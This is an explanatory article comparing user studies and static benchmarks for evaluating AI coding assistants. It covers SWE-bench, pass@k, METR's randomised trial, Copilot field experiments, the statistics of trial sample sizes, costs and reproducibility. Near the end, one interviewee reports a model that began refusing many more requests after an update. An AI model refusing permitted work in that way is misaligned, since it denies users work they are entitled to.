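# User studies and static benchmarks for coding assistants: cost, reproducibility and validity

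## What are the two main ways to evaluate a coding assistant?

A coding assistant is an AI system that helps people write or change software. The two main ways to evaluate one are user studies and static benchmarks. In a user study, researchers measure people while they work with the assistant, or ask them about it. In a static benchmark, the assistant attempts a fixed set of programming tasks on its own, and a program grades the answers.

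Coding assistants take three forms, which many products now combine. A completion tool suggests the next line, or a whole function, while the programmer types. A chat assistant answers questions and writes code on request, and the programmer decides what to do with the reply. An agent carries out a task by searching the project, editing files, running commands and trying again when something breaks. The code editor Cursor, for example, has both a chat window and an agent (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The form affects how natural each kind of test is. A completion is useful only if a programmer reads and keeps it, so testing one without a programmer is a little artificial. An agent that works alone for an hour is already close to the benchmark setting, although someone still has to write the request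 and check the result.

People also use evaluations to answer different questions. Buyers mostly want a ranking and a price, and Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is typical of what they get. It scores each model together with its harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it on tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the Codex harness scored 67, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, and cost less than half as much per task.

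A developer wants to know whether an assistant will make the working day better, not only faster. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI lets them do that they could not do before. In response, 45% described doing familiar work faster, while 36.9% described work they had previously been unable to do. A researcher may want to know something narrower, such as how much of a change in output the assistant caused.

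Readers can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales deck and reorganises a team around the model. The score means that the model resolved 70% of 500 bug reports and change requests alone, but it doesn't measure how the team would perform with the model.

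### How a static benchmark works

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, an example of a static benchmark, from issues (bug reports and feature requests) on the code-hosting site GitHub. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a good task from sympy, a Python library for algebra. A user had reported that the function kernS crashed on the input (2*x)/(x-1), because the code used a variable before giving it a value.

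The harness gives the model the text of that report and the project's full code as it stood before anyone fixed the bug. The model can edit any file. Its edits form a patch, a list of lines to add and remove, which the harness applies to the original code. The harness then runs two groups of tests that the model was not shown. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the broken code and pass once the bug is fixed; here the test checks that kernS returns the right fraction for that same input. The "pass-to-pass" tests passed before the fix and must still pass after it, which catches patches that break something else. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes. The pass rate is the share of tasks resolved, so in a set of 500 this bug accounts for 0.2 percentage points.

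The sympy task, like the others in the benchmark, came from existing work on a Python project. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes that someone must accept) from 12 such projects. They kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each fix and discarded any task where no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks, each with an answer key that a developer had already written while working on the project.

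A benchmark score depends on both the model and the harness. OpenAI pointed out that GPT-4 scored anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% on a 300-task subset of SWE-bench with different harnesses.

Chance matters too, since a model can give a different answer each time. The usual way to handle this comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who popularised a measure called pass@k: the probability that at least one of k attempts passes the tests. They estimate it like this:

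pass@k = the average, over all problems, of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts the model made at a problem, c is the number that passed, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n all fail. If a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and 3 pass, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. There are 45 ways to draw two attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 0.53. The simpler calculation, 1 − (1 − 0.3)², gives 0.51, and this method underestimates pass@2 on average.

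The score depends heavily on k. Codex, the OpenAI model in that paper, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. But a programmer using a completion tool sees one suggestion and usually has no tests ready for choosing among a hundred. For most users the relevant figure is pass@1, which SWE-bench-style leaderboards normally show.

### From HumanEval to SWE-Bench Pro

Chen and colleagues tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises they wrote by hand, with an average of 7.7 tests each. Researchers had mostly graded generated code by how closely it resembled a reference solution. This works badly because two programs can look quite different and do the same thing, or differ by one character and behave differently. HumanEval helped make running the code the standard way to grade it.

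Two years later, SWE-bench tested models on whole projects instead of exercises. Its codebases average 438,000 lines, and the best model at the time, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. Some tasks turned out to be unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI paid for 93 developers to screen 1,699 tasks, and 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) then assembled 1,865 harder tasks from 41 repositories for *SWE-Bench Pro*, with reference solutions averaging 107 lines across four files. They published only 731 of the tasks, partly to limit contamination, which is the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data.

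In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), OpenAI reported that the best pass rate on those public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro because of faulty tasks. It had abandoned SWE-bench Verified a few months earlier, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

Newer benchmarks are meant to grade more of what a project's maintainers care about. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) has 100 tasks that engineers wrote from scratch. It gives partial credit, but a patch must meet some conditions regardless of what else it gets right. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 67.3%. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), open-source maintainers set the criteria for code they would accept, and Claude Opus 5.5 also leads there, with 45.5%. Cognition sells its own coding agent, so this is a vendor's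 benchmark.

### How a user study works

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, ran about as simple a user study as one can design. They wanted to know whether GitHub Copilot, then a completion tool, made programmers faster. (Several of them worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.)

The researchers advertised on Upwork, a site for freelancers, made 166 offers and got 95 acceptances. Pay ranged from $20 to $160, with more for finishing sooner. They randomly assigned 45 people to work with Copilot and 50 to work without it, though the second group could still search the web. Random assignment makes the study a randomised controlled trial. It should spread good programmers about evenly between the groups, so researchers can attribute a difference in time to the tool.

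All participants then wrote the same small web server in JavaScript. Each participant's time ran from when their copy of the starter code appeared until a submission first passed all 12 tests. Those with Copilot averaged 71 minutes and those without it averaged 161, so the Copilot group took 55.8% less time.

Only 35 people in each group completed the task and the survey, and the averages cover only those who finished the task. Random assignment determined who started in each group but not who dropped out, so the comparison is somewhat weaker than the word "randomised" suggests.

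Other researchers randomise differently. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) gave each of 44 participants one task with Copilot and a different task without it, in a balanced order, so that each person served as their own comparison. In the study by Becker and colleagues, 16 developers together listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do on projects they knew well, and a simulated coin flip decided for nearly every task whether they could use AI.

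User studies that measure time need a rule for when timing starts. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) started timing in its ten-person laboratory study only after participants had read the instructions and said they were ready. Peng and colleagues included the time people spent reading the task description. Either rule is acceptable, but the two studies' times shouldn't be compared.

A user study's findings can depend on which outcomes it measures. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers two short tasks with an unfamiliar Python library and let a random half use a chat assistant. The assistant did not save a statistically significant amount of time, meaning any difference could easily have been due to chance. But those who had it scored 17% lower on a quiz about the library afterwards, an effect the study would have missed if it had measured only time.

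In a timed trial, such as those of Peng and colleagues and Shen and Tamkin, researchers measure how long people take to do assigned tasks with or without the assistant. Other kinds of evidence from people are cheaper to collect. A human rating is a person's judgement of the assistant's output, such as a vote between two answers or the acceptance of a suggestion. A self-report is the user's own account. For example, Peng and colleagues' participants guessed, on average, that Copilot raised productivity by 35%. Records of everyday work are data that developers produce anyway, such as the number of pull requests they open in a month.

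### Reproducibility, validity and uncertainty

A procedure is reproducible if repeating it on the same materials gives the same result. For example, a saved patch for the sympy bug should pass or fail the same tests next year as it does today, if the software environment is the same. To allow this, Deng and colleagues packaged each task's environment as a Docker image, a frozen copy of the code and everything it needs to run. They ran the reference tests several times and dropped tasks whose tests passed only some of the time. Results are less predictable when the model is asked for a new patch, and Pigott ran every model five times.

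A replication is a new study of the same question with new participants or data, such as one that hires another 95 freelancers to write the web server. This is usually the closest researchers can come to repeating a user study. They can reanalyse the old data, but they can't repeat the study under the same conditions with the same programmers, who now have experience writing the server.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what people say it measures. A pass rate is a decent measure of whether code does what the tests check, but a much weaker measure of usefulness. *Do LLM coding benchmarks measure real-world utility?* (Reiter, 2025) lists clarity, security, running speed, debugging time and how well the model works with human developers among the things SWE-bench omits. User studies have the same problem when they count the wrong thing. Becker and colleagues note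 that an assistant can increase the number of lines or pull requests without more work getting done, because the code is wordier or developers split one change into several.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, tasks, tools and times. It concerns, for example, whether a saving on a toy web server carries over to a million-line codebase that a developer has worked on for years. Peng and colleagues said that their result might not generalise to other tasks and languages. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that every extension to a broader population has found a smaller effect, and that a field experiment at three organisations found one roughly half the original size.

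A 95% confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected a result. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true value. For the time saving of 55.8% that Peng and colleagues found, the interval runs from 21% to 89%. So Copilot probably did help those freelancers with that task, but the size of the saving is very uncertain. Small studies produce wide intervals like this. They also have low statistical power, so they can easily miss a real effect.

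Benchmarks have the same issue, although reporting scores to a decimal place can hide it. If a model passes 67 of 100 tasks sampled from a larger set of similar work, the 95% confidence interval is roughly nine points either way. With that much uncertainty, it is unsurprising that Pigott found no statistically significant difference between Claude Opus 5.5 (67.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (63.7%).

### Why benchmarks are more common

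Danassis and Goel (2025), in *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?*, count both productivity studies and human ratings as user-centred evaluation. They call these methods insightful but "costly", with results that are "difficult to reproduce", which they say is why static benchmarks are more common.

This seems to explain why researchers use benchmarks, but convenience has no bearing on construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A cheap, repeatable test could still replace a user study if its scores reliably predicted what happens when people use the assistant. In January 2025, Reiter knew of no data on whether a model that does well on SWE-bench also does well in a workplace study.

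## Why does a controlled productivity study cost so much?

A controlled productivity study is expensive mainly because researchers have to pay skilled people for many hours of work. Programming tasks vary so much in length that a few can't show whether an assistant saved any time. The trial by Becker and colleagues is a good example because they published their hours, pay and instructions in unusual detail. They ran it for METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI systems can do. The review *Vibe Coding* counts the trial as the first independent randomised one among the studies it covers.

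### METR's trial of early 2025

The 16 developers regularly contributed to large open-source projects, which averaged about 1.1 million lines of code. On average, they had five years of experience with their project. When the developers listed their tasks, the researchers asked them to split any longer than two hours where possible. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers flipped the simulated coin only after the forecasts, so the assignment could not influence them.

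One task was to fix a bug in stdlib, a JavaScript library. A function for splitting text into sentences returned an extra "sentence" for each exclamation mark after the first in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!". The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI, or 45 minutes with it. The coin flip assigned the task to be done without AI, and the developer finished in 24 minutes.

Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most chose Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could use a search engine but no generative AI.

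Developers reported how long they worked before submitting a pull request and any time they spent on changes after another developer had reviewed it, but not the time they spent waiting for the review. If the later changes were not counted, a developer could look fast by submitting poor code.

Self-reported times may be inaccurate, so the researchers compared them with screen recordings. On the recorded tasks, AI increased working time by 24% according to the developers' reports and 25% according to the recordings. About 12% of tasks had not been reviewed by the end of the study, so the researchers used the average post-review time for these. They also tested extreme assumptions, such as adding an hour to every unreviewed AI task and nothing to the other unreviewed tasks. The estimated slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%.

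To estimate the productivity effect, they fitted this model:

log T = α + β·A + γ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if it wasn't, and ε is the variation not explained by the rest of the model. A 20% increase in time adds the same amount to log T for a ten-minute task as for a four-hour one. The estimated proportional change in time with AI is e^β − 1. In this trial β was about 0.17, so tasks took 19% longer with AI.

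METR (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as +2% to +39%. The interval only just excludes zero, so the trial is much better evidence against a large time saving than for any particular slowdown. A plain comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be somewhat bigger (developers had forecast 116 minutes for them without AI, against 106 for the rest). The model uses these forecasts to correct for the difference, which noticeably changes the estimate.

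The result applies to early-2025 tools, since developers did most of the tasks in February and March of that year. By early 2026, METR thought AI was probably helping developers more than this trial had found. The setting was also hard for an assistant. Becker and colleagues found evidence that the developers' long experience and the size of the projects both contributed to the slowdown, and they note that the result is compatible with large time savings on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

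### What the developers believed

Before the coin flips, the developers' forecasts implied that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and offered them money for accuracy. The economists predicted a 39% cut on average and the machine-learning experts 38%.

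The developers had a decent idea of which tasks would be long, since their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. They also had some sense of where AI would help, because the slowdown disappeared on the tasks where they expected the biggest savings. But they misjudged the average effect of AI, and finishing the study barely changed their minds.

It isn't clear why. The recordings show that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. Instead, they spent time prompting, waiting and checking output, and they were idle for slightly more of the time. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. Perhaps an hour of prompting and waiting feels shorter than an hour of coding, though the trial wasn't designed to test that.

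Researchers could avoid most of the expense of a controlled study by using a survey, but only if developers could accurately report how much time an assistant saved them. In this case, a survey would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

### The wage bill

Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of recordings, 29% of the hours developers spent on their tasks. The total was therefore about 493 hours, which fits with 246 tasks at an average of 2.0 hours. At $150 an hour, that comes to roughly $74,000, or $300 a task.

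Calls, interviews and paperwork took each developer less than five more hours, which adds at most $12,000. The researchers also paid three developers whose work they had to leave out. Two contributed to projects that paused development, and the third used AI on many tasks where it was forbidden.

The hourly rate is high because experienced maintainers are scarce and have other things to do. When METR offered $50 an hour in a second trial, it concluded that the lower pay had probably put some developers off. Other fields have the same difficulty. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run trials of AI assistance. One had used law students to study legal work because practising lawyers cost too much, which leaves open whether the result holds for lawyers.

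Becker and colleagues paid by the hour because they worried that a bonus for each finished task would tempt developers to split their work into smaller pieces or lower their standards. Peng and colleagues offered a bonus for speed, which was reasonable for a single task with a fixed set of tests.

### Why the sample must be large

Suppose researchers want to know whether an assistant changes task time by 20%. They assign n tasks to be done with the assistant and n without it, then compare the average log times of the two groups. Even if the assistant has no effect, the averages will differ somewhat because one group will happen to get more of the long tasks.

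Let σ be the spread (standard deviation) of log completion time. The average of n tasks then has variance σ²/n, and the difference between two such averages has variance 2σ²/n. For the trial to detect an effect reliably, the effect has to be large compared with the square root of that variance. Solving for n gives the standard formula, which *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) states in a more general form:

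n per arm = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ²/δ²

Here δ is the true effect on the log scale, so if a task takes 20% longer, δ is log 1.2, or about 0.18. The value z₁ is 1.96 for 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. The value z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists.

The sample size also depends on σ. For example, if σ = 1 and the typical task takes two hours, about two thirds of tasks will take between 44 minutes and five and a half hours, which seems plausible for ordinary programming. Detecting a 20% difference would then require about 470 tasks per arm. At $100 an hour, wages for both arms would be roughly $190,000. Detecting a 5% difference would require about 6,600 tasks per arm and $2.6 million in wages. Because the formula squares δ, halving the difference roughly quadruples the cost.

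A team choosing between two leading assistants is likely to care whether one makes its work even 5% faster than the other. Under the assumptions above, detecting that difference would take 13,200 tasks, or about 54 trials the size of METR's. One person working full time would need 13 years to complete them. An affordable trial can show that an assistant helps a lot, but it can't rank two assistants that are nearly as good as each other, whereas rerunning a benchmark on a second model needs no participants.

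Real trials are usually far smaller than these figures. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees came from several fields and had a median sample of 110 participants. A coding trial of that size, with one task per participant and σ = 1, would reliably detect a reduction in completion time only if it were around 40% or more. Peng and colleagues found a larger reduction, on a task that suited the tool well.

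Some researchers want stricter statistical standards, which cost more. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims about the effects of AI, on the grounds that false positives in a young field set bad precedents. At that threshold, the trial to detect a 20% difference needs 800 tasks per arm instead of 470 and costs about $320,000.

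### How researchers lower the variance

Researchers can't do much about δ, but they can reduce σ, for example by asking developers to forecast how long each task will take. If a developer correctly predicts that a task will take three hours, the analysis can account for its length instead of treating it as noise. Forecasts that have a correlation of 0.6 with actual times explain 0.6², or 36%, of the variance and reduce the required sample by the same share, from 470 tasks per arm to about 300 in the example above. Forecasting takes only a few minutes of each developer's time. It works even if the forecasts are badly biased, as long as they track which tasks are longer and are made before the tasks are randomly assigned.

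The published confidence interval shows roughly how much noise remained in METR's trial. On the log scale, an interval from +2% to +39% corresponds to a standard error of about 0.079, which implies a remaining standard deviation of about 0.62 with 136 and 110 tasks in the two groups. The table recalculates the illustration with this value, again assuming two hours a task and $100 an hour.

| True difference in time | Tasks per arm, σ = 1 | Wages | Tasks per arm, σ = 0.62 | Wages |
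|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95 | $38,000 | 36 | $14,000 |
| 20% | 470 | $190,000 | 180 | $72,000 |
| 10% | 1,730 | $690,000 | 660 | $260,000 |
| 5% | 6,600 | $2.6 million | 2,500 | $1.0 million |

Careful design cuts the cost by more than half, but telling two similar assistants apart still costs about a million dollars. METR's trial was a little too small to reliably detect even a 20% slowdown, with roughly a 64% chance of doing so.

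The forecasts probably explain only part of the low spread. The researchers asked for tasks of two hours or less, so the times varied less to begin with. One developer described the result as the usual kind of work "sampled from the small end". Choosing similar tasks makes a trial cheaper but less like a normal month of work, so some of the saving comes from giving up external validity.

A forum post, *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes a much cheaper study. Engineers would do about 50 tasks with each new model, and researchers would compare their times with estimates of how long the tasks take without AI. At an hour per task, the post estimates a cost of around $10,000 per model. The study could detect the kind of change the author has in mind, such as an 80-hour project that now takes a small fraction of the time, but it is too small to compare one model with the next.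 Even with a spread as low as METR's, 50 tasks per model would reliably detect only differences of about 40% or more.

Researchers can also have each programmer do some tasks with the assistant and some without. Some programmers are much faster than others, and this design largely cancels out those differences. In *Using the SOCIO Chatbot for UML Modelling* (2024), an experiment in which teams drew software diagrams, the power calculation put the variance in completion time at 2.09 between teams and 0.3 within a team. Most of the noise in a comparison of different teams would therefore have come from differences in who was on them.

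The drawback is that one task can affect the next, which statisticians call a carry-over effect. A developer might learn something about the codebase from the assistant and use it an hour later on a task without AI, which would make the assistant look less useful than it is. Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, argues more broadly that METR's trial violates an assumption of the usual analysis of experiments, that the treatment of one unit has no effect on the outcome of another.

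In the study by Becker and colleagues, developers chose the order of their tasks after they knew which ones allowed AI, and the researchers accept that they can't fully rule out that this biased the result. If developers did the no-AI tasks while they were fresh, for example, AI would look worse than it was. But no developer reported choosing the order that way, and the bias would have to be quite large to make the 24% saving developers had expected look like a 19% slowdown.

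### Assigning tasks or developers

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by assigning each developer to work either always with the assistant or never with it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises choosing the unit of assignment based on where such interference is likely. If colleagues build on each other's AI-written code, researchers may have to assign entire teams instead.

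The problem is statistical power, which METR gives as a disadvantage of this design. Fifteen tasks by one developer carry less information than fifteen tasks by fifteen developers, because a fast developer tends to be fast on all of them. With m tasks per developer, the required number of tasks grows by this factor:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose that differences between developers account for a share ρ = 0.2 of the variance, each developer does 15 tasks, and the assistant helps everyone equally. Detecting a 20% difference with σ = 1 then takes about 1,790 tasks per arm instead of 470, an increase by a factor of 3.8. The trial needs roughly 240 developers and $720,000 in wages. If every developer instead does half of their tasks with the assistant, the differences between developers cancel out and only 80% of the variance remains. The trial then needs about 50 developers and $150,000.

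The penalty can be smaller in practice. In METR's data, who the developer was mattered little once the model included the forecast, presumably because slower developers also forecast longer times. But splitting the 16 developers into two arms would have left only eight in each, so one unusual developer would have made up an eighth of that arm's evidence.

### Costs besides wages

Becker and colleagues looked for candidates through their own contacts, on Reddit and among contributors to the 250 most popular projects on GitHub. They got 51 replies to a survey and held 31 introductory calls to end up with 16 developers. Each developer then had a half-hour training call, usually a few check-ins, and an exit interview of up to an hour. The $74,000 doesn't cover the two researchers who led the project, or the people thanked in the paper for data collection (six), technical support (two) and help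 with operations (seven).

Research on people usually needs informed consent and often an ethics committee's approval, which takes time. Researchers also have to make sure that the group without AI doesn't use it. This is harder than keeping a drug from the control group in a drug trial, because almost anyone can open a chatbot. The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites and an amnesty at the end for participants to admit cheating without losing their pay. Becker and colleagues relied on screen recordings, and found AI use in 3 of the 54 no-AI recordings they labelled.

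Labelling recordings is slow. The labellers had to know how to program and how Cursor worked, because they sorted each stretch of video into one of 27 activities, to within about ten seconds. The researchers checked a tenth of the labels and paid a $250 bonus for accuracy. Of the 143 labelled hours, 84 remained for the detailed analysis after the researchers removed broken recordings, cases of cheating and cases where the video and the reported time disagreed.

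Someone also has to check the quality of the work, since a developer can always save time by doing a worse job. METR's trial got much of this checking at no extra cost because the projects' own reviewers read the code before accepting it. A study with invented tasks has to pay for reviewers or rely on automatic tests, which miss some of what a reviewer would notice.

The best published figure for the full cost of a study comes from another field, biology. In a post on the lessons of a biology trial, METR (2026) puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out laboratory procedures, some with AI and some with only the internet. It took a team of four more than a year.

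The post nevertheless argues that cost is less of a barrier than people assume, and that capable staff are harder to find than money. It points out that one well-known biology benchmark cost $2.9 million to build and another an estimated $0.4 million. It adds that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is easy once the participants are there. This is a fair point about recruitment, ethics approval and software, which researchers pay for once, but it applies less well to wages in a coding trial. Each extra model needs its own few hundred tasks to reach the same precision, and each task takes someone two hours.

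A trial also takes months, and the models change in the meantime. Four new frontier models came out while the biology trial was running. A model can also change under the same name. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed saw a model start refusing many more requests after an update, while the study was still in preparation. If an update reaches everyone at once, the comparison between the groups can still be fair, but the result describes the average of two products. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the model version for the whole study, if the model's developer lets them, but their precise estimate may then be for a model that many users have already replaced.

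## Why are user studies hard to repeat, and why do their results differ?

Since 2022, several research groups have published randomised trials of AI completion tools, with estimates ranging from no clear benefit to a saving of more than half the working time. The trials differed in their participants, tasks, tools and measures all at once, so it is hard to say why the results disagree. Repeating one of them exactly would help, but the tool and the programmers have usually changed by the time anyone tries.

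### Four studies of completion tools

*Expectation vs. Experience* (Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman, 2022) reported one of the first trials. Its 24 participants, all but one of them students, each received a $20 gift card. Each wrote one short Python program with GitHub Copilot and another with Intellisense, an ordinary completion feature that suggests one word or symbol at a time. Each program had to remove two columns from a data file, collect the links on a web page, or draw a chart.

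Participants who finished took 9 minutes 18 seconds on average with Copilot and 10 minutes 23 seconds with Intellisense. If the tools were equally fast, a difference at least that large would turn up about half the time (p = 0.53). The paper gives no confidence interval, but the p-value implies that Copilot's effect could range from roughly 44% less time than Intellisense to 23% more. Five participants failed to finish within about 20 minutes with Copilot, compared with two with Intellisense. Three of those five got stuck debugging incorrect code that Copilot had written. Even so, 19 of the 24 participants preferred Copilot.

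In May and June 2022, Peng and colleagues also tested Copilot in a web-server trial, where it saved freelancers 55.8% of their time on the task. The share of participants who finished was 7 percentage points higher with Copilot, but the confidence interval runs from 11 points lower to 25 points higher. According to the review *Vibe Coding*, the time saving from this one exercise became the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it covers.

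Two years later, in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues at Google (2024) used the web server task as the starting point for a harder one, meant to be closer to real work at the company. The 96 participants, all Google engineers, had to edit ten existing C++ files so that a new service would write messages to Google's internal storage. Half of them could use three AI features: code completion, a tool that adapts pasted code to its surroundings, and one that edits code from a written instruction.

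Engineers with AI took an average of 96 minutes, and those without it took 114. After adjusting for factors such as seniority and hours of coding per day, the researchers estimated that AI reduced the time by 21%, with an interval from a 40% reduction to a 3% increase. The effect was barely statistically significant before the adjustment (p = 0.038) and just missed significance after it (p = 0.086).

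*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Management Science*) analysed three much larger field experiments. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer had each offered Copilot to a randomly chosen group of their developers in 2022 or 2023. The developers did their normal jobs instead of assigned tasks, and the researchers counted the pull requests they completed each week.

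Many developers ignored the offer of Copilot. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and over the first 29 weeks the invited group completed only 3.9% more pull requests than the control group. To estimate the effect on developers who used Copilot, the researchers essentially divided this difference by the gap in use between the groups. The gap averaged about 18 percentage points, which gives an estimated increase of 22%. Their preferred method gives more weight to the weeks when the gap was widest, and it yields 27%. Dividing by a small number also multiplies the error, so the confidence interval is very wide even though the trial had more than 1,500 developers.

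In the table, a minus sign means less time. The intervals for the field experiments come from the published standard errors.

| Trial | Participants | Work and tool | Measure | Effect of the tool (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaithilingam and colleagues | 24, nearly all students | Short Python programs, Copilot | Time | −10% (about −44% to +23%) |
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers | JavaScript web server, Copilot | Time | −56% (−89% to −21%) |
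| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers | C++ logging service, internal tools | Time | −21% (−40% to +3%) |
| Cui and colleagues, Microsoft | 1,521 developers | Normal work, Copilot | Weekly pull requests | +27% (+2% to +53%) |
| Cui and colleagues, Accenture | 316 developers | Normal work, Copilot | Weekly pull requests | +18% (−19% to +55%) |
| Cui and colleagues, manufacturer | 3,030 developers | Normal work, Copilot | Weekly pull requests | +54% (−30% to +138%) |
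| Cui and colleagues, combined | 4,867 developers | Normal work, Copilot | Weekly pull requests | +26% (+6% to +46%) |

### How much of the spread is real?

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different units. *Vibe Coding* says the field experiments roughly halved the effect that Peng and colleagues found, but that compares 26% more output with 55.8% less time. Someone who needs 55.8% less time per task can finish 126% more tasks in the same hours. Completing 26% more pull requests in the same hours means spending 21% less time on each, which is well under half of 55.8% (and happens to match the Google estimate).

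This conversion assumes that developers spend all their time on work that Copilot can speed up. If half the time behind each pull request instead goes to meetings and reviews that Copilot doesn't affect, the coding itself must have taken 41% less time to produce the same gain, which is not far from the result with the freelancers. We can't tell from the records whether this happened, because they show pull requests and not hours.

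Chance could explain much more of the variation. The confidence intervals in Peng et al. and Paradis et al. overlap, and a rough test of the difference between their estimates gives a p-value of about 0.09. The three companies' estimates of 18%, 27% and 54% differ by less than one would expect from their standard errors. METR's first trial, which found a 19% slowdown, is harder to explain by chance. The same rough test comparing it with the Google result gives a p-value of about 0.01.

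If the difference between the freelancers' results and the Google engineers' is real, it has many possible causes. The freelancers wrote a small program almost from nothing, earned more for finishing sooner, and used the Copilot of 2022. The engineers edited existing code in a different language, inside a large company's infrastructure, with Google's own tools of 2024. Paradis and colleagues think the participants' backgrounds matter most, which is plausible, but two results aren't enough to tell which of five or six differences was the cause. Having Google engineers write the original web server with the same internal tools would have shown whether the task was responsible.

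The evidence on how experience affects the gains from coding assistants is mixed. Peng and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced programmers, as did Cui and colleagues in their field data. In a trial at Google, more senior engineers seemed to gain slightly more, but the trial was far too small to establish a difference (p = 0.71).

With only three companies in their field experiments, Cui and colleagues say they can't pinpoint why the results differed, but their appendix lists several possible reasons. Accenture works for many clients and probably uses more of the rare programming languages that Copilot handles badly. Its managers urged people to use the tool, so some may have signed up to please them, whereas Microsoft's developers mostly got an email and could sign up if they expected a benefit. A pull request also means something different at each company. Before the trials,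 Microsoft developers completed 0.86 a week and Accenture developers 0.13.

Results also depend on the choice of analysis. An early preview of the project, *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, put the gain at Microsoft between 12.9% and 21.8%, depending on the statistical model. The later estimate is 27.4%, and a simpler method that doesn't rely only on the random assignment gives 7.6%. The companies hadn't registered an analysis plan in advance. Peng added the project to a trial registry in October 2024, after all three experiments had ended (*The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work*, 2024). A second team could reasonably have reported a different headline figure from the same data, although the researchers' reasons for the final method are sensible and they didn't necessarily pick a flattering number.

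Studies also disagree about code quality. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (Mohamed, Assi and Guizani, 2026) reviewed 39 studies and found that most reported considerable benefits but contradicted each other on whether assistants make code better or worse. In the field experiments, for example, the share of builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program) that succeeded fell by 17% with Copilot at Accenture. At Microsoft it barely changed, and reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests.

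### Why researchers can rarely repeat a trial exactly

Repeating the web-server trial exactly would require Copilot as it was in May 2022, running on OpenAI's Codex model. GitHub runs the tool on its own servers, so outside researchers couldn't save a copy, and the product it now sells under that name is very different. Any study of a hosted model has this problem. *What Limits Us?* (2026), a study of the limitations language researchers admit to in their papers, quotes one team's warning that its GPT-4 results may be hard to reproduce if the service changes. A model with downloadable weights avoids the problem, provided someone also keeps the software around it.

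Companies' tools and data are usually closed. Paradis and colleagues will send their task instructions on request, but the task needs Google's internal systems, and people outside Google can't use the AI features. The researchers acknowledge the risk in evaluating their own company's tools, and say Google's intellectual property made it hard to hand the study to an outside firm. The journal version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* comes with data files that let others check the calculations, but outsiders can't see the code the developers wrote or find out which manufacturer took part.

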